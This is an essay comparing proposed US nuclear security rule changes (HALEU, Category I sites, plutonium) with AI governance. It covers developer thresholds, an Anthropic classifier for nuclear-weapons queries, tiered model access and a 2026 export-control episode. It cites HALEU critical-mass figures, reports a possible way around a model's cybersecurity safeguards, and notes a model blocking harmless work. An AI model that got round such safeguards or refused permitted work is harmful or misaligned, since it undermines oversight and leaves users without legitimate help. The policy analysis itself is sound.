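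Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the main aim of the proposed changes is to save owners money. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), his organisation objects that guards would no longer have to prevent a release larger than the one at Three Mile Island. The numbers support this objection, since the new target for guards, 250 millisieverts (25 rem), is about 250 times the highest estimated dose there. On the standard assumption of 5% per sievert, that dose would add a 1.25% risk of fatal cancer. It is an odd target because the NRC itself cautions in its regulations that 25 rem is not meant as an acceptable emergency dose to the public. The Union also warns that owners could replace their armed guards with local police, but does not mention that the NRC would have to approve this first.

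The savings are small compared with the damage an attack could do. If a successful attack cost $100 billion, about as much as Fukushima's compensation and clean-up, saving $50 million a year would be worthwhile only if it raised the annual chance of such an attack across all American reactors by less than one in 2,000, a change too small to measure.

These changes concern reactors, so they don't contradict the two-part position, but the usual arguments for lighter licensing do little to support them. The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter an attacker who expects to die, and the accident record shows little about sabotage, so someone could consistently want faster construction permits and still want to keep the guards.

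### New rules for Category II material

The rules for guarding Category II material date from 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered extra security at fuel factories with Category I or Category III material. It issued no such orders for Category II because no fuel factory held any. Only research reactors did, and the NRC handled their security through individual letters in 2002 and 2003. As a result, factories making ordinary reactor fuel had security orders written after 2001, while the general rules for HALEU, which is more sensitive, were more than twenty years older.

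The NRC proposes to replace "early" detection of intruders and thieves with "prompt" detection. Licensees would also have to delay the bulk theft of material, use several layers of protection and have backup measures for bad weather or broken equipment. The NRC could add or remove requirements to suit a particular site.

Delay matters because an alarm is useful only if help arrives before the thieves leave. Suppose thieves need 20 minutes to break in, load a truck and drive away, and the police need 15 minutes to respond. If the alarm sounds after two minutes, the police arrive at minute 17, in time to stop them, but if it sounds after ten, the police arrive at minute 25, after the thieves have left. The site can fix this by detecting the thieves sooner or by making the material harder to remove.

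The Union of Concerned Scientists calls this part of the proposal a "bright spot". This part is the clearest case of the NRC tightening control of material while relaxing rules for reactors. The new standard could also help applicants, because a company planning a HALEU factory would no longer have to negotiate its security requirements starting from an outdated rule.

Licensees that comply with the present rule would not have to change anything. This could leave older sites with weaker protection, but the NRC says every current holder of Category II material already has an approved security plan that meets the new objectives. Outsiders cannot check this because the details are secret. But reactor owners that store Category II or III material on their land outside the fenced "protected area" might need to improve its security, which the NRC considers necessary for adequate protection.

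Another provision comes very close to the two-part position. A reactor exempt from most of the sabotage rule would still have to follow the applicable rules against theft of its fuel. The owner of a small reactor that could not release much radiation might therefore need few guards against saboteurs but would still have to protect fresh HALEU from thieves.

A proposed change to staff vetting is harder to reconcile with controlling weapons material. Owners of new reactors must currently start their full vetting programme before fuel arrives, but the proposal would let them wait until they load it into the reactor. The NRC reasons that fresh fuel is no more dangerous on site than it was in transit. That is a good argument about radiation, but giving off little radiation also makes fresh HALEU easier to steal than used fuel. The rules against theft would still apply during the wait, so the added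 risk depends largely on how well those rules screen staff.

Companies still need permission to hold the material. Radiant, which is developing a 1-megawatt reactor, has applied for a licence to receive fuel in Oak Ridge, store it and prepare it for use. On 23 November the NRC published a finding that the work would have no significant environmental impact, but it had not granted the licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). Later stages, such as fuelling a reactor there, would need separate licences.

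### The dispute over HALEU

How strictly to guard HALEU depends on whether someone could make a bomb from it without enriching it further. In "The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium", published in Science in 2024, Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin (who helped design the first hydrogen bomb) and Frank von Hippel argued that making such a bomb would be practical. They estimated that several hundred to about 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75% could produce an explosion at least as large as the Hiroshima bomb's.

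The amount of uranium needed for a weapon rises gradually as enrichment falls, and the paper did not claim that uranium suddenly becomes usable at 20%. Without a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons, a sphere of weapon-grade uranium must weigh about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction. At 19.75% enrichment it must weigh nearly 800 kg, and at 15% more than 1,300 kg. Reflectors reduce all of these amounts. The paper recommended limiting reactor fuel to 10% or 12% enrichment, or else protecting more highly enriched fuel as if it were weapons-usable. It also called for the government's weapons laboratories to review the question.

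The 20% line matters because many rules depend on it. In the United States, no quantity of HALEU counts as Category I. Abroad, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, but allows a year for uranium below 20% because it assumes a government would have to enrich it further. If Kemp and his co-authors are right, a country with a large store of HALEU might be only days from a bomb, and inspectors could find out too late.

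The national laboratories and the Science paper both accept that HALEU could be used directly in a weapon, but they disagree about how hard that would be. The laboratories called it "impractical but not impossible". A weapon that is too heavy for a missile might still fit in a truck or a ship, so what is impractical for an army may not be for terrorists. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the most relevant weapons calculations are classified.

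Reactor developers can reply that research reactors have used HALEU for decades, and that the United States encouraged many of them to switch from highly enriched uranium to HALEU. Kemp and his co-authors answer that those reactors hold small amounts, while new power reactors could need tonnes. Experience with research reactors may therefore not be reassuring about factories that handle much more of the material.

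The form of the fuel also makes a difference. X-energy's reactor would use graphite balls, each containing about 7 grams of uranium enriched to about 15.5%. Thieves who wanted one significant quantity (75 kg of uranium-235) would need:

75 kg ÷ 0.155 = 484 kg of uranium

484 kg ÷ 0.007 kg = about 69,000 balls

At roughly 200 grams each, the balls would weigh about 14 tonnes, and the thieves would still have to separate the uranium from the graphite, so stealing enough finished fuel would be very difficult. The fuel's design offers less protection at the factory, where workers handle the uranium before sealing it into the balls, and hardly any against a government that owns the factory.

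Lowering the limit would force many designers to redesign their reactors or pay for much stricter security, because they chose HALEU to make reactors smaller or to refuel them less often. The NRC's proposal leaves the 20% line where it is and strengthens protection within Category II. This is a reasonable response to the risk of theft in the United States, since delaying thieves is worthwhile even if a HALEU bomb would be hard to build. It would not protect against a foreign government that already owns the fuel, which is the greater danger according to the Science paper.

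### Exercises at Category I sites

The strictest American rules apply to the two commercial factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, that make highly enriched fuel for the Navy. The NRC proposes to cut their required security exercises from four a year to at most three. Each shift would take part in at least two tactical drills, one against a mock attack team. Each site would also hold at least one full mock attack a year, but each shift that carries out the defence plan would need to take part only once every three years.

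The NRC says annual training would maintain the guards' skills, and that the changes would make the rules for the factories consistent with those for power reactors. But the case for the two-part position depends on treating factories and reactors differently, because guards at these factories have to prevent theft as well as sabotage. So the reactor rules are a poor guide to how often these guards should practise, and with only two sites the savings cannot be large.

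The reduction is modest, and the owners could keep their current programmes. Since 2005, Congress has also required the NRC to evaluate security at the most sensitive sites at least once every three years, using mock attacks. But the change still loosens controls on weapons-usable material, even though the two-part position is supposed to leave those controls unchanged.

The NRC would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in several places, including its general standard for protecting Category I material, as the Breakthrough Institute had asked. The change may not remove any guards, because the commissioners already treat the two phrases as equivalent, but the rules would no longer have a phrase indicating that bomb material requires more certainty than equipment such as a pump.

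The proposal also removes special security rules for reactors that use mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. The NRC says these rules have never applied to any applicant or licensee. They require extra protection against theft but exempt reactors from the full Category I rules for this fuel, so removing them could make security stricter if the full Category I rules then applied. The final text should make clear whether they would, because the government is now looking for companies to turn plutonium into fuel.

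### Reprocessing and surplus plutonium

Only one commercial reprocessing plant has operated in the United States, at West Valley in New York from 1966 to 1972. President Reagan lifted Carter's restriction on reprocessing in 1981, but companies could not make the business profitable. Anyone building a plant today would need a licence under Part 50, which was written mainly for reactors.

A second NRC proposal of June 2026 would license reprocessing under Part 70, alongside other work with nuclear material. *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure* (Patel, 2026) describes it as revising several "regulatory handoffs" outside the reactor licence. *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* (ExecutiveGov) still listed it as a proposal in late October and said it was meant to speed up development of advanced fuels.

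Part 70 suits a reprocessing plant, which is a chemical plant, better than rules about reactor cores do. Moving reprocessing to Part 70 would not take plutonium out of Category I, and the plant would still need guards under Part 73 and material accounting under Part 74. On a narrow view, the proposal fixes a mismatch in the licensing rules and leaves controls on the material in place.

But plutonium is easiest to control before anyone separates it from used fuel. A plant that processed 100 tonnes of ordinary used fuel a year would separate about 1 tonne of plutonium, or 125 significant quantities, and measurement error alone could hide the loss of more than one. Making such plants easier to license could therefore increase the danger even if security and accounting rules stayed the same. Supporters of newer reprocessing methods reply that these keep plutonium mixed with uranium and other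 elements. The mixture is less convenient for making a bomb, but a government with trained chemists could purify it.

At least one developer, Oklo, plans fast reactors that can run on recycled fuel, and in September 2025 it announced a reprocessing plant for Tennessee. The Energy Department also chose Oklo for its programme of pilot fuel lines, small factories that the department authorises itself. Under the NRC's proposal, these lines would not need an NRC licence as long as they remained non-commercial. The department has guarded weapons material for decades, so the exemption would not necessarily make theft easier. But the department would be supervising companies whose progress it promotes, a conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission also had.

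"Non-commercial" may also be hard to define. A company might make fuel for a demonstration reactor on a pilot line, then later sell the same fuel from the same building. It would then need an NRC licence, but by then it would already have the equipment, the staff and the material.

A smaller exemption appeared on 5 October as a direct final rule, a fast procedure the NRC uses for changes it expects to be uncontroversial. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026), Energy Department contractors would no longer need individual approval to use nuclear material in some off-site training, such as courses for police and first responders. The risk is probably small, but for some special nuclear material the rule replaces advance approval with trust that contractors will meet the conditions, and it is unclear how anyone would check that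 they do.

The offer of surplus plutonium goes much further. For years the government planned to dilute plutonium left over from the Cold War and bury it in New Mexico. In Executive Order 14302, signed the same day as the order on the NRC, President Trump told the Energy Department to stop most of that work and make the plutonium available for reactor fuel. In October 2025, the department invited companies to apply for it. Press reports put the amount at about 20 tonnes, or 2,500 significant quantities.

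The case for the offer is that the plutonium already exists, and a reactor would use up some of it and leave the rest mixed with highly radioactive waste. The plutonium could also supply developers who cannot get enough HALEU. But companies would first have to move it from guarded federal sites, turn it into fuel and store that fuel at reactors, and each step would give thieves an opportunity. Burial would also require moving the plutonium, but it would avoid the other two steps. The government's earlier attempt to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel failed in 2018, when it cancelled an unfinished factory in South Carolina after costs had risen by billions of dollars.

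In September 2025 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Don Beyer and John Garamendi, all Democrats, objected that the plan broke with long-standing bipartisan policy and raised serious proliferation concerns. Their concern about the example it sets is reasonable, because American diplomats will find it harder to tell South Korea that it doesn't need plutonium fuel while their own government is giving plutonium to reactor companies.

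The offer also weakens one of the best arguments for the two-part position, which is that hardly any company needs plutonium. If the government creates customers for plutonium, they will have the same reasons as reactor builders to complain about delay and expense, and officials will have to weigh security against jobs and electricity.

### Exports and enrichment

The export rule is the hardest to judge because critics had no draft to examine, and its title, "Revisions to Export Requirement", doesn't specify whether it concerns reactor parts, fuel or plutonium. Simpler licences for reactor parts would fit the two-part position, but easier exports of separated plutonium would not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed it as a final rule under Part 110, with no period for public comment. Agencies may skip public comment on foreign affairs, so its absence doesn't indicate that the NRC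 was weakening controls. The NRC first planned to issue the rule on 30 January 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's December 2025 schedule, but the date later moved to 18 June and then to 27 August.

The Energy Department has eased nuclear technology exports to Thailand, Morgan Lewis reported, but its rules still require specific permission to share enrichment or reprocessing technology with any country. This limit is clearer, and it is similar to the one Kroenig's work supports.

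At home, the NRC is also approving enrichment plants faster. In 2026 it licensed a laser enrichment plant in Kentucky after a 16-month review, two months ahead of schedule, according to its announcement, *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2026). The plant would recover uranium from old stockpiles. Campbell explains that the new time limits for contested hearings also cover some enrichment plants and fuel factories, generally on the 18-month track. A fast review can be as strict as a slow one, and the United States needs fuel that does not come from Russia. But if the plant succeeds commercially, other countries may want to copy its laser technology, which could be easier to hide than centrifuges.

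### Half the security inspections

The NRC's commissioners have already approved changes to its routine inspection programme, which need no new regulation. The changes cut resources for security inspections by about 50% and for safety inspections by about 38%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*. They also affect the mock attacks the NRC uses to test guards. The law firm calls the accompanying revisions to reactor oversight the most substantial since the present system began in 2000.

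The routine programme covers operating power reactors. The NRC inspects the Category I factories separately, so the figure does not mean it has halved inspections of weapons-grade uranium. The distinction will matter less as reactors begin to use HALEU, because reactor inspectors will then check the protection of more sensitive fuel.

The timing is also awkward because the security proposal replaces many fixed requirements with broader goals, and the NRC says it would use inspections to check whether existing licensees' new methods are adequate. An inspector can easily count ten armed responders, but needs time and expertise to judge whether seven responders and better cameras offer the same protection. Flexible rules therefore give the agency a reason to spend more on inspection, at least until it learns how licensees use them.

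The Union of Concerned Scientists also says that the NRC has eliminated the security office it created after the September 2001 attacks. The office's work may continue, since its staff can move elsewhere in the agency. But experienced people are leaving and inspection resources are falling, so the NRC needs to give stronger evidence that the work is still being done.

### Cutting burdens without regard to the material

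A government that followed the principle of controlling material would guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium most strictly and hesitate to make more of either available. The Category II rules follow that principle, but the reduction in Category I exercises and the offer of surplus plutonium go against it. Licensing reprocessing under Part 70 is closer to Devanney's view that companies and countries may produce dangerous material as long as someone keeps track of it.

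A simpler explanation fits most of the changes better. Officials told to reduce burdens have looked for savings wherever licensees have costs, including at Category I sites. They added requirements mainly where old rules had left a gap that also made licensing unpredictable for new companies. The tighter HALEU rules may therefore result as much from the industry's need for clear standards as from any decision to exempt bomb material from deregulation.

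Supporters of the two-part position can fairly say that they did not design these changes, and that drawing the line badly doesn't make it wrong to draw one. But the rules for reactors and for weapons-usable material are both in Part 73 and share the same wording, and the same shrinking agency enforces them, so a general order to cut costs can easily affect both. Congress or the president could reduce that risk by exempting Category I material from deregulation targets and requiring a separate security review before anyone makes plutonium easier to produce or obtain.

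## Drawing the same line for AI: open deployment, restricted dangerous capabilities

The AI version of the two-part position treats general-purpose models the way the nuclear version treats reactors. Companies could train, sell and improve them without prior approval, and courts and existing laws would deal with most harm afterwards. Only approved people could use a few catastrophic capabilities, which correspond to plutonium. These would substantially help someone kill large numbers of people or do comparable damage, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into the systems that run a power grid.

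In "Governance of Superintelligence" (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a similar division. They wrote that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need inspection by a body like the IAEA, but they wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below a high threshold without licences or audits. Their proposal separated weaker models from stronger ones. AI companies in 2026 also draw a line within a single model, by limiting some uses to vetted users.

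### What corresponds to plutonium

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology disagree about what corresponds to fissile material. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that people who talk about non-proliferation in AI usually mean controls on chips. Others mean a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or the help it gives users.

| In AI | Closest nuclear counterpart | Usual control |
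|---|---|---|
| A general model on public sale | Power reactor | Few limits before release, under the two-part position |
| Advanced chips | Centrifuges | Export licences |
| The weights of a very capable model | Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Protection against theft |
| Answers to dangerous questions | Weapon designs and technical advice | Refusals, monitoring and vetted access |

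Chips resemble centrifuges because both are equipment for making something dangerous, although chips have far more ordinary uses. Model weights are more like plutonium, since someone who steals them avoids most of the cost of producing them. Most of the limits that AI companies now place on users apply to the models' answers, which are more like the know-how that the Energy Department controls under Part 810 than like nuclear material.

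AI could be easier to control than bombs in one respect. A bomb can be made from either uranium or plutonium, so both have to be controlled. *Verifying Restrictions* concludes that someone using AI to automate research banned by an international agreement would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so denying them either one would usually be enough to stop them.

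A model's capabilities are much harder to measure than uranium, which an inspector can weigh and test for enrichment. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a poor score may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompts, tools or extra training. *Verifying Restrictions* acknowledges that nobody can yet put an upper bound on what a model can do. A regulator who classified models by capability could therefore put a model in too low a category and discover the mistake after its release.

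### Nuclear regulation as a warning

Thierer uses nuclear power to warn against regulating AI too early, though he blames excessive precaution in general and does not name the NRC. In his interview with the R Street Institute, he calls attempts to limit computing power a "war on computation" and compares them to the overregulation of nuclear energy. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar comparison in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), calling the failure to build nuclear power widely perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

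The argument for open deployment depends on learning from experience. In his draft for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer says that most failures of algorithms will be mundane and hard to foresee. Rules written in advance would then block useful products and miss many of the real problems, which developers find and correct only after releasing a system. He also worries that established AI companies will use regulation to keep out competitors.

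Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Deregulation* (2025) illustrates the cost of preventing that kind of learning, although it discusses only reactors. The small-reactor designer NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour to get a design certified, and it still needed a licence to build anything. Similar delays would hurt AI developers more because they replace their products so quickly. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 and its successor twelve weeks later. The NRC took 18 months to review TerraPower's permit, which counts as fast for a reactor but would cover six such intervals.

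This is a good argument against licensing every new model, but it applies less to a narrow limit on help with biological weapons, because most users would lose nothing if a model refused to give that help. The nuclear history is also weaker evidence than Thierer and Andreessen suggest, since Eash-Gates and colleagues linked only about 30% of the rise in American construction costs to safety requirements.

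Thierer makes exceptions for weapons but rejects limits on computing power, the closest thing in AI to controls on centrifuges. He argues that a more powerful system is not necessarily more dangerous. He is right that computing power is a crude measure, because the same amount could train a model to forecast the weather or to break into computers. Supporters of limits can reply that a crude measure is better than none if officials cannot measure dangerous abilities directly.

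### Nonproliferation or resilience

The best-known case for applying nuclear methods to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, developers would protect model weights from theft, and models would refuse dangerous requests from users the developer had not vetted. Rival governments have a reason to cooperate, since none of them wants terrorists to have biological weapons. To restrain the rivals themselves, the paper relies on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage another's attempt to dominate through AI.

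The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to maintain the same restrictions. Criminals could ignore a licensing rule that honest developers would have to obey. If only a few companies could build advanced models, a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products, and outside researchers would have less chance to find it.

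The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* develops the contrast with nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium gave governments a physical bottleneck to control, and AI has no equivalent. The paper estimates that the public gets access to the abilities of the most advanced models within a few months, partly through open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It also asks supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release or limit where AI researchers can travel.

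Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks whether or not AI helped the attacker. For computer security, they would pay experts to find flaws and help hospitals, schools and power companies defend themselves. They point out that automated tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone can download these tools, and defenders have made good use of them.

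Part of their argument supports the two-part nuclear position better than they suggest. They want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. This would leave general technology unrestricted and control a physical input that an attacker needs, as governments do with plutonium. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could support the same measures. The two sides disagree over whether to restrict the model as well, and the case for doing so is strongest where there is no physical input to control. Cyberattacks fit the nuclear comparison worst because someone attacking a computer network needs no pathogen or plutonium.

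A delay of a few months could still be valuable. If a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, the developer may need only weeks to fix it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and that attackers may temporarily gain an advantage. Their examples of older tools are less reassuring now, because those tools mostly found flaws for a person to exploit, while AI agents in 2026 carried out attacks themselves.

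Governments have had to update nuclear nonproliferation controls too, though more slowly than they may have to update AI controls. Exporting countries added equipment lists in the 1970s, the IAEA introduced stronger inspections in 1997, and laser enrichment may require more changes. Nuclear officials usually had decades to adjust to a new method, whereas AI officials may have less than a year.

### Learning from nuclear safety

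The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, uses the nuclear comparison for the opposite purpose to Thierer's. In its report *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the safety specialists Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that AI companies are helping to weaken nuclear rules that took decades to develop. The companies' demand for electricity for data centres has pressured regulators to abandon LNT and ALARA before anyone has tested a replacement. Some have invested in the reactor companies that would supply them, so they may have a financial reason to want quick approvals.

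The report cites projected AI demand of 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt, so meeting the upper figure would take about 50 reactors, more than half the number now operating in the United States. Guerra and Khlaaf say nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years. Reactors that companies start now could therefore do little to meet demand in 2028, which makes AI a poor reason to rush a safety review.

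But it does not show that faster licensing is a mistake. A reactor that opens in 2036 can power homes, factories or whatever data centres exist by then, and the alternative may be gas, which kills more people per unit of electricity. The NRC has also kept LNT despite pressure from the White House. The AI Now Institute has a stronger point about who makes such decisions. Its *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that the president told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments on radiation limits, even though both have reasons to want AI adopted quickly.

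Guerra and Khlaaf also describe how AI could link reactor licensing to weapons proliferation. Companies want language models to draft licensing documents, and a model with access to sensitive nuclear data might reveal it to someone trying to build a weapon. The risk depends on what data the model receives. Much of a conventional reactor's licence application is public, so a company could let AI draft the public parts without giving it enrichment technology or security plans.

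### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI developers decide when to restrict a model by comparing its capabilities with thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and "CB-2" if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's safety tests, concludes "with some uncertainty" that the underlying model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

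OpenAI divides dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level.

Nuclear thresholds are the same for every company, so two kilograms of plutonium is Category I material no matter who holds it. Each AI developer, by contrast, writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that developers have taken over the decision of how much risk society will accept, which should belong to the public. Scientists can estimate how likely an accident is, but whether people should tolerate that likelihood is also a political question. Guerra and Khlaaf trace this distinction to Chauncey Starr,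 an engineer who helped establish the study of nuclear risk in the late 1960s.

Developers can answer that they had to choose a threshold because legislators hadn't provided one, and that they see a new model's abilities before anyone else does. Those reasons justify a temporary arrangement, but they don't justify letting a company that earns money from releasing a model keep the final say on whether it is safe enough.

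### A filter for questions about nuclear weapons

One company limit deals directly with nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. In a top-secret computing environment, its experts tried to get dangerous information from a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After about a year, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that revealed no classified information.

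Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations. It looks for signs of weapons development and is supposed to ignore ordinary questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The company announced it in August 2025 and applied it to part of Claude's traffic. The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

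These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful:

Share of all prompts labelled wrongly: 100% − 96.2% = 3.8%

Share of harmful prompts missed: 100% − 94.8% = 5.2%

Harmful share of the test: 3.8 ÷ 5.2 = 73%

That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 44% chance of getting all 80 right. Real users rarely ask for help with a bomb, so even with a 1% error rate, most of the conversations it flagged would be innocent. If 100,000 people discussed nuclear topics and ten of them wanted a weapon, the classifier would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

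Anthropic found that during a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. It seems useful for choosing which conversations to review more closely, but a flag is weak evidence against a particular user.

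American law already covers some of this information. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, even if a private person worked it out independently. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The Act makes it a crime to share such data in order to harm the United States. It doesn't require AI companies to monitor conversations. Anthropic says other developers can adopt similar safeguards "if they choose".

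If this filter failed, the damage would probably be limited, because someone who learned how a bomb works would still need the material, as Libya did. Preventing harm with similar filters is harder in cybersecurity, where the answer may be all an attacker needs.

### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic applies a broader version of this approach to its most capable models. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, had safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards covered certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic offered the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, called Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

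The versions released on 1 September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also have the same weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards block some tasks that could help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Life scientists could apply through one programme at launch, and Anthropic planned to open another for cybersecurity soon afterwards. At first, only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

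Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless work because the company chose a wide safety margin. It reduces this problem in one area through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest repairs for human review. Enterprise customers can use it without getting direct access to Mythos 5.1. Russia's supply of finished fuel to the Bushehr reactor is a similar arrangement.

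OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. As with Fable and Mythos, the developer decides which requests are too dangerous and whom to trust.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The US government briefly imposed a binding limit of its own in 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials were worried about a possible way around safeguards on certain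 cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said the government had not given it a detailed written explanation.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the company shut off both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After two weeks, the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, DW reported.

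The Energy Department's nuclear rules also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a company can check in advance which technology and countries those rules cover. Anthropic had no comparable list for AI models. Fortune (2026) notes that the possibility of another sudden shutdown could be a concern for Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

Thierer's supporters could fairly cite this episode, because a concern about one kind of misuse left people without a general model that many of them used for ordinary work. Supporters of restrictions can reply that the safeguards may have been faulty and that the government had no better law for dealing with them. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US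 Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such a process would require permission in advance, or something close to it, but under published standards that a company could prepare for and challenge.

### Who has to obey

| Limit | What it restricts | Who decides | Whether a law requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear classifier | Conversations that suggest weapons development | Anthropic, using the NNSA's indicators | No |
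| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Some biology and cybersecurity work | Anthropic | No law requires this particular division |
| GPT-6 Astra | The strongest cybersecurity functions | OpenAI | No law requires this particular division |
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Yes, for 18 days |
| Category I rules | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | NRC | Yes, and a company needs a licence before it receives the material |

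The company limits are partly binding. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But each company sets the thresholds in its own framework and can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

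The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a code of practice gives them one way to show compliance. The European Commission can demand information, test a model, impose fines and, if necessary, order a model off the market. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a general model, and neither specifies who may use its cybersecurity functions.

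Nuclear rules leave much less to the company than AI rules do. Anyone who owns one gram or more of plutonium must keep records of it, whether the owner is a university or a large corporation. The main duties in California's AI law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could release a dangerous model without publishing a safety framework. NRC inspectors can enter a fuel plant and compare its records with the material on site. Anthropic invites outside specialists to test its models and publishes many of the results, but it chooses the testers. A careful company may set stricter limits than a law would, but it cannot make its competitors do the same.

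Companies can also change their own limits quickly. In June, the government suspended Fable 5 over a possible way to make it search for software flaws. Fable 5.1, released less than three months later, lets every user look for flaws in source code. The change may be sensible, since programmers need to find flaws to fix them, and Anthropic still blocks riskier requests. But a fuel company that wanted to treat Category I plutonium as Category II would have to persuade the NRC to change its rules, and outsiders would normally have a chance to object first.

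## Whether a dangerous capability can be separated from a general AI model

A policy of deregulating AI while controlling its dangerous uses would be easier to enforce if those uses depended on an input that ordinary users don't need, as bombs depend on plutonium. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so the division between them doesn't rely on such an input. The main candidates for such an input are specialised training data, model weights, large computing clusters and, outside the model, laboratory materials such as synthetic DNA.

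### Data, weights, chips and DNA

The table applies the conditions that make fissile material controllable.

| Condition | Specialised training data | Model weights | Large computing clusters | Synthetic DNA and similar materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
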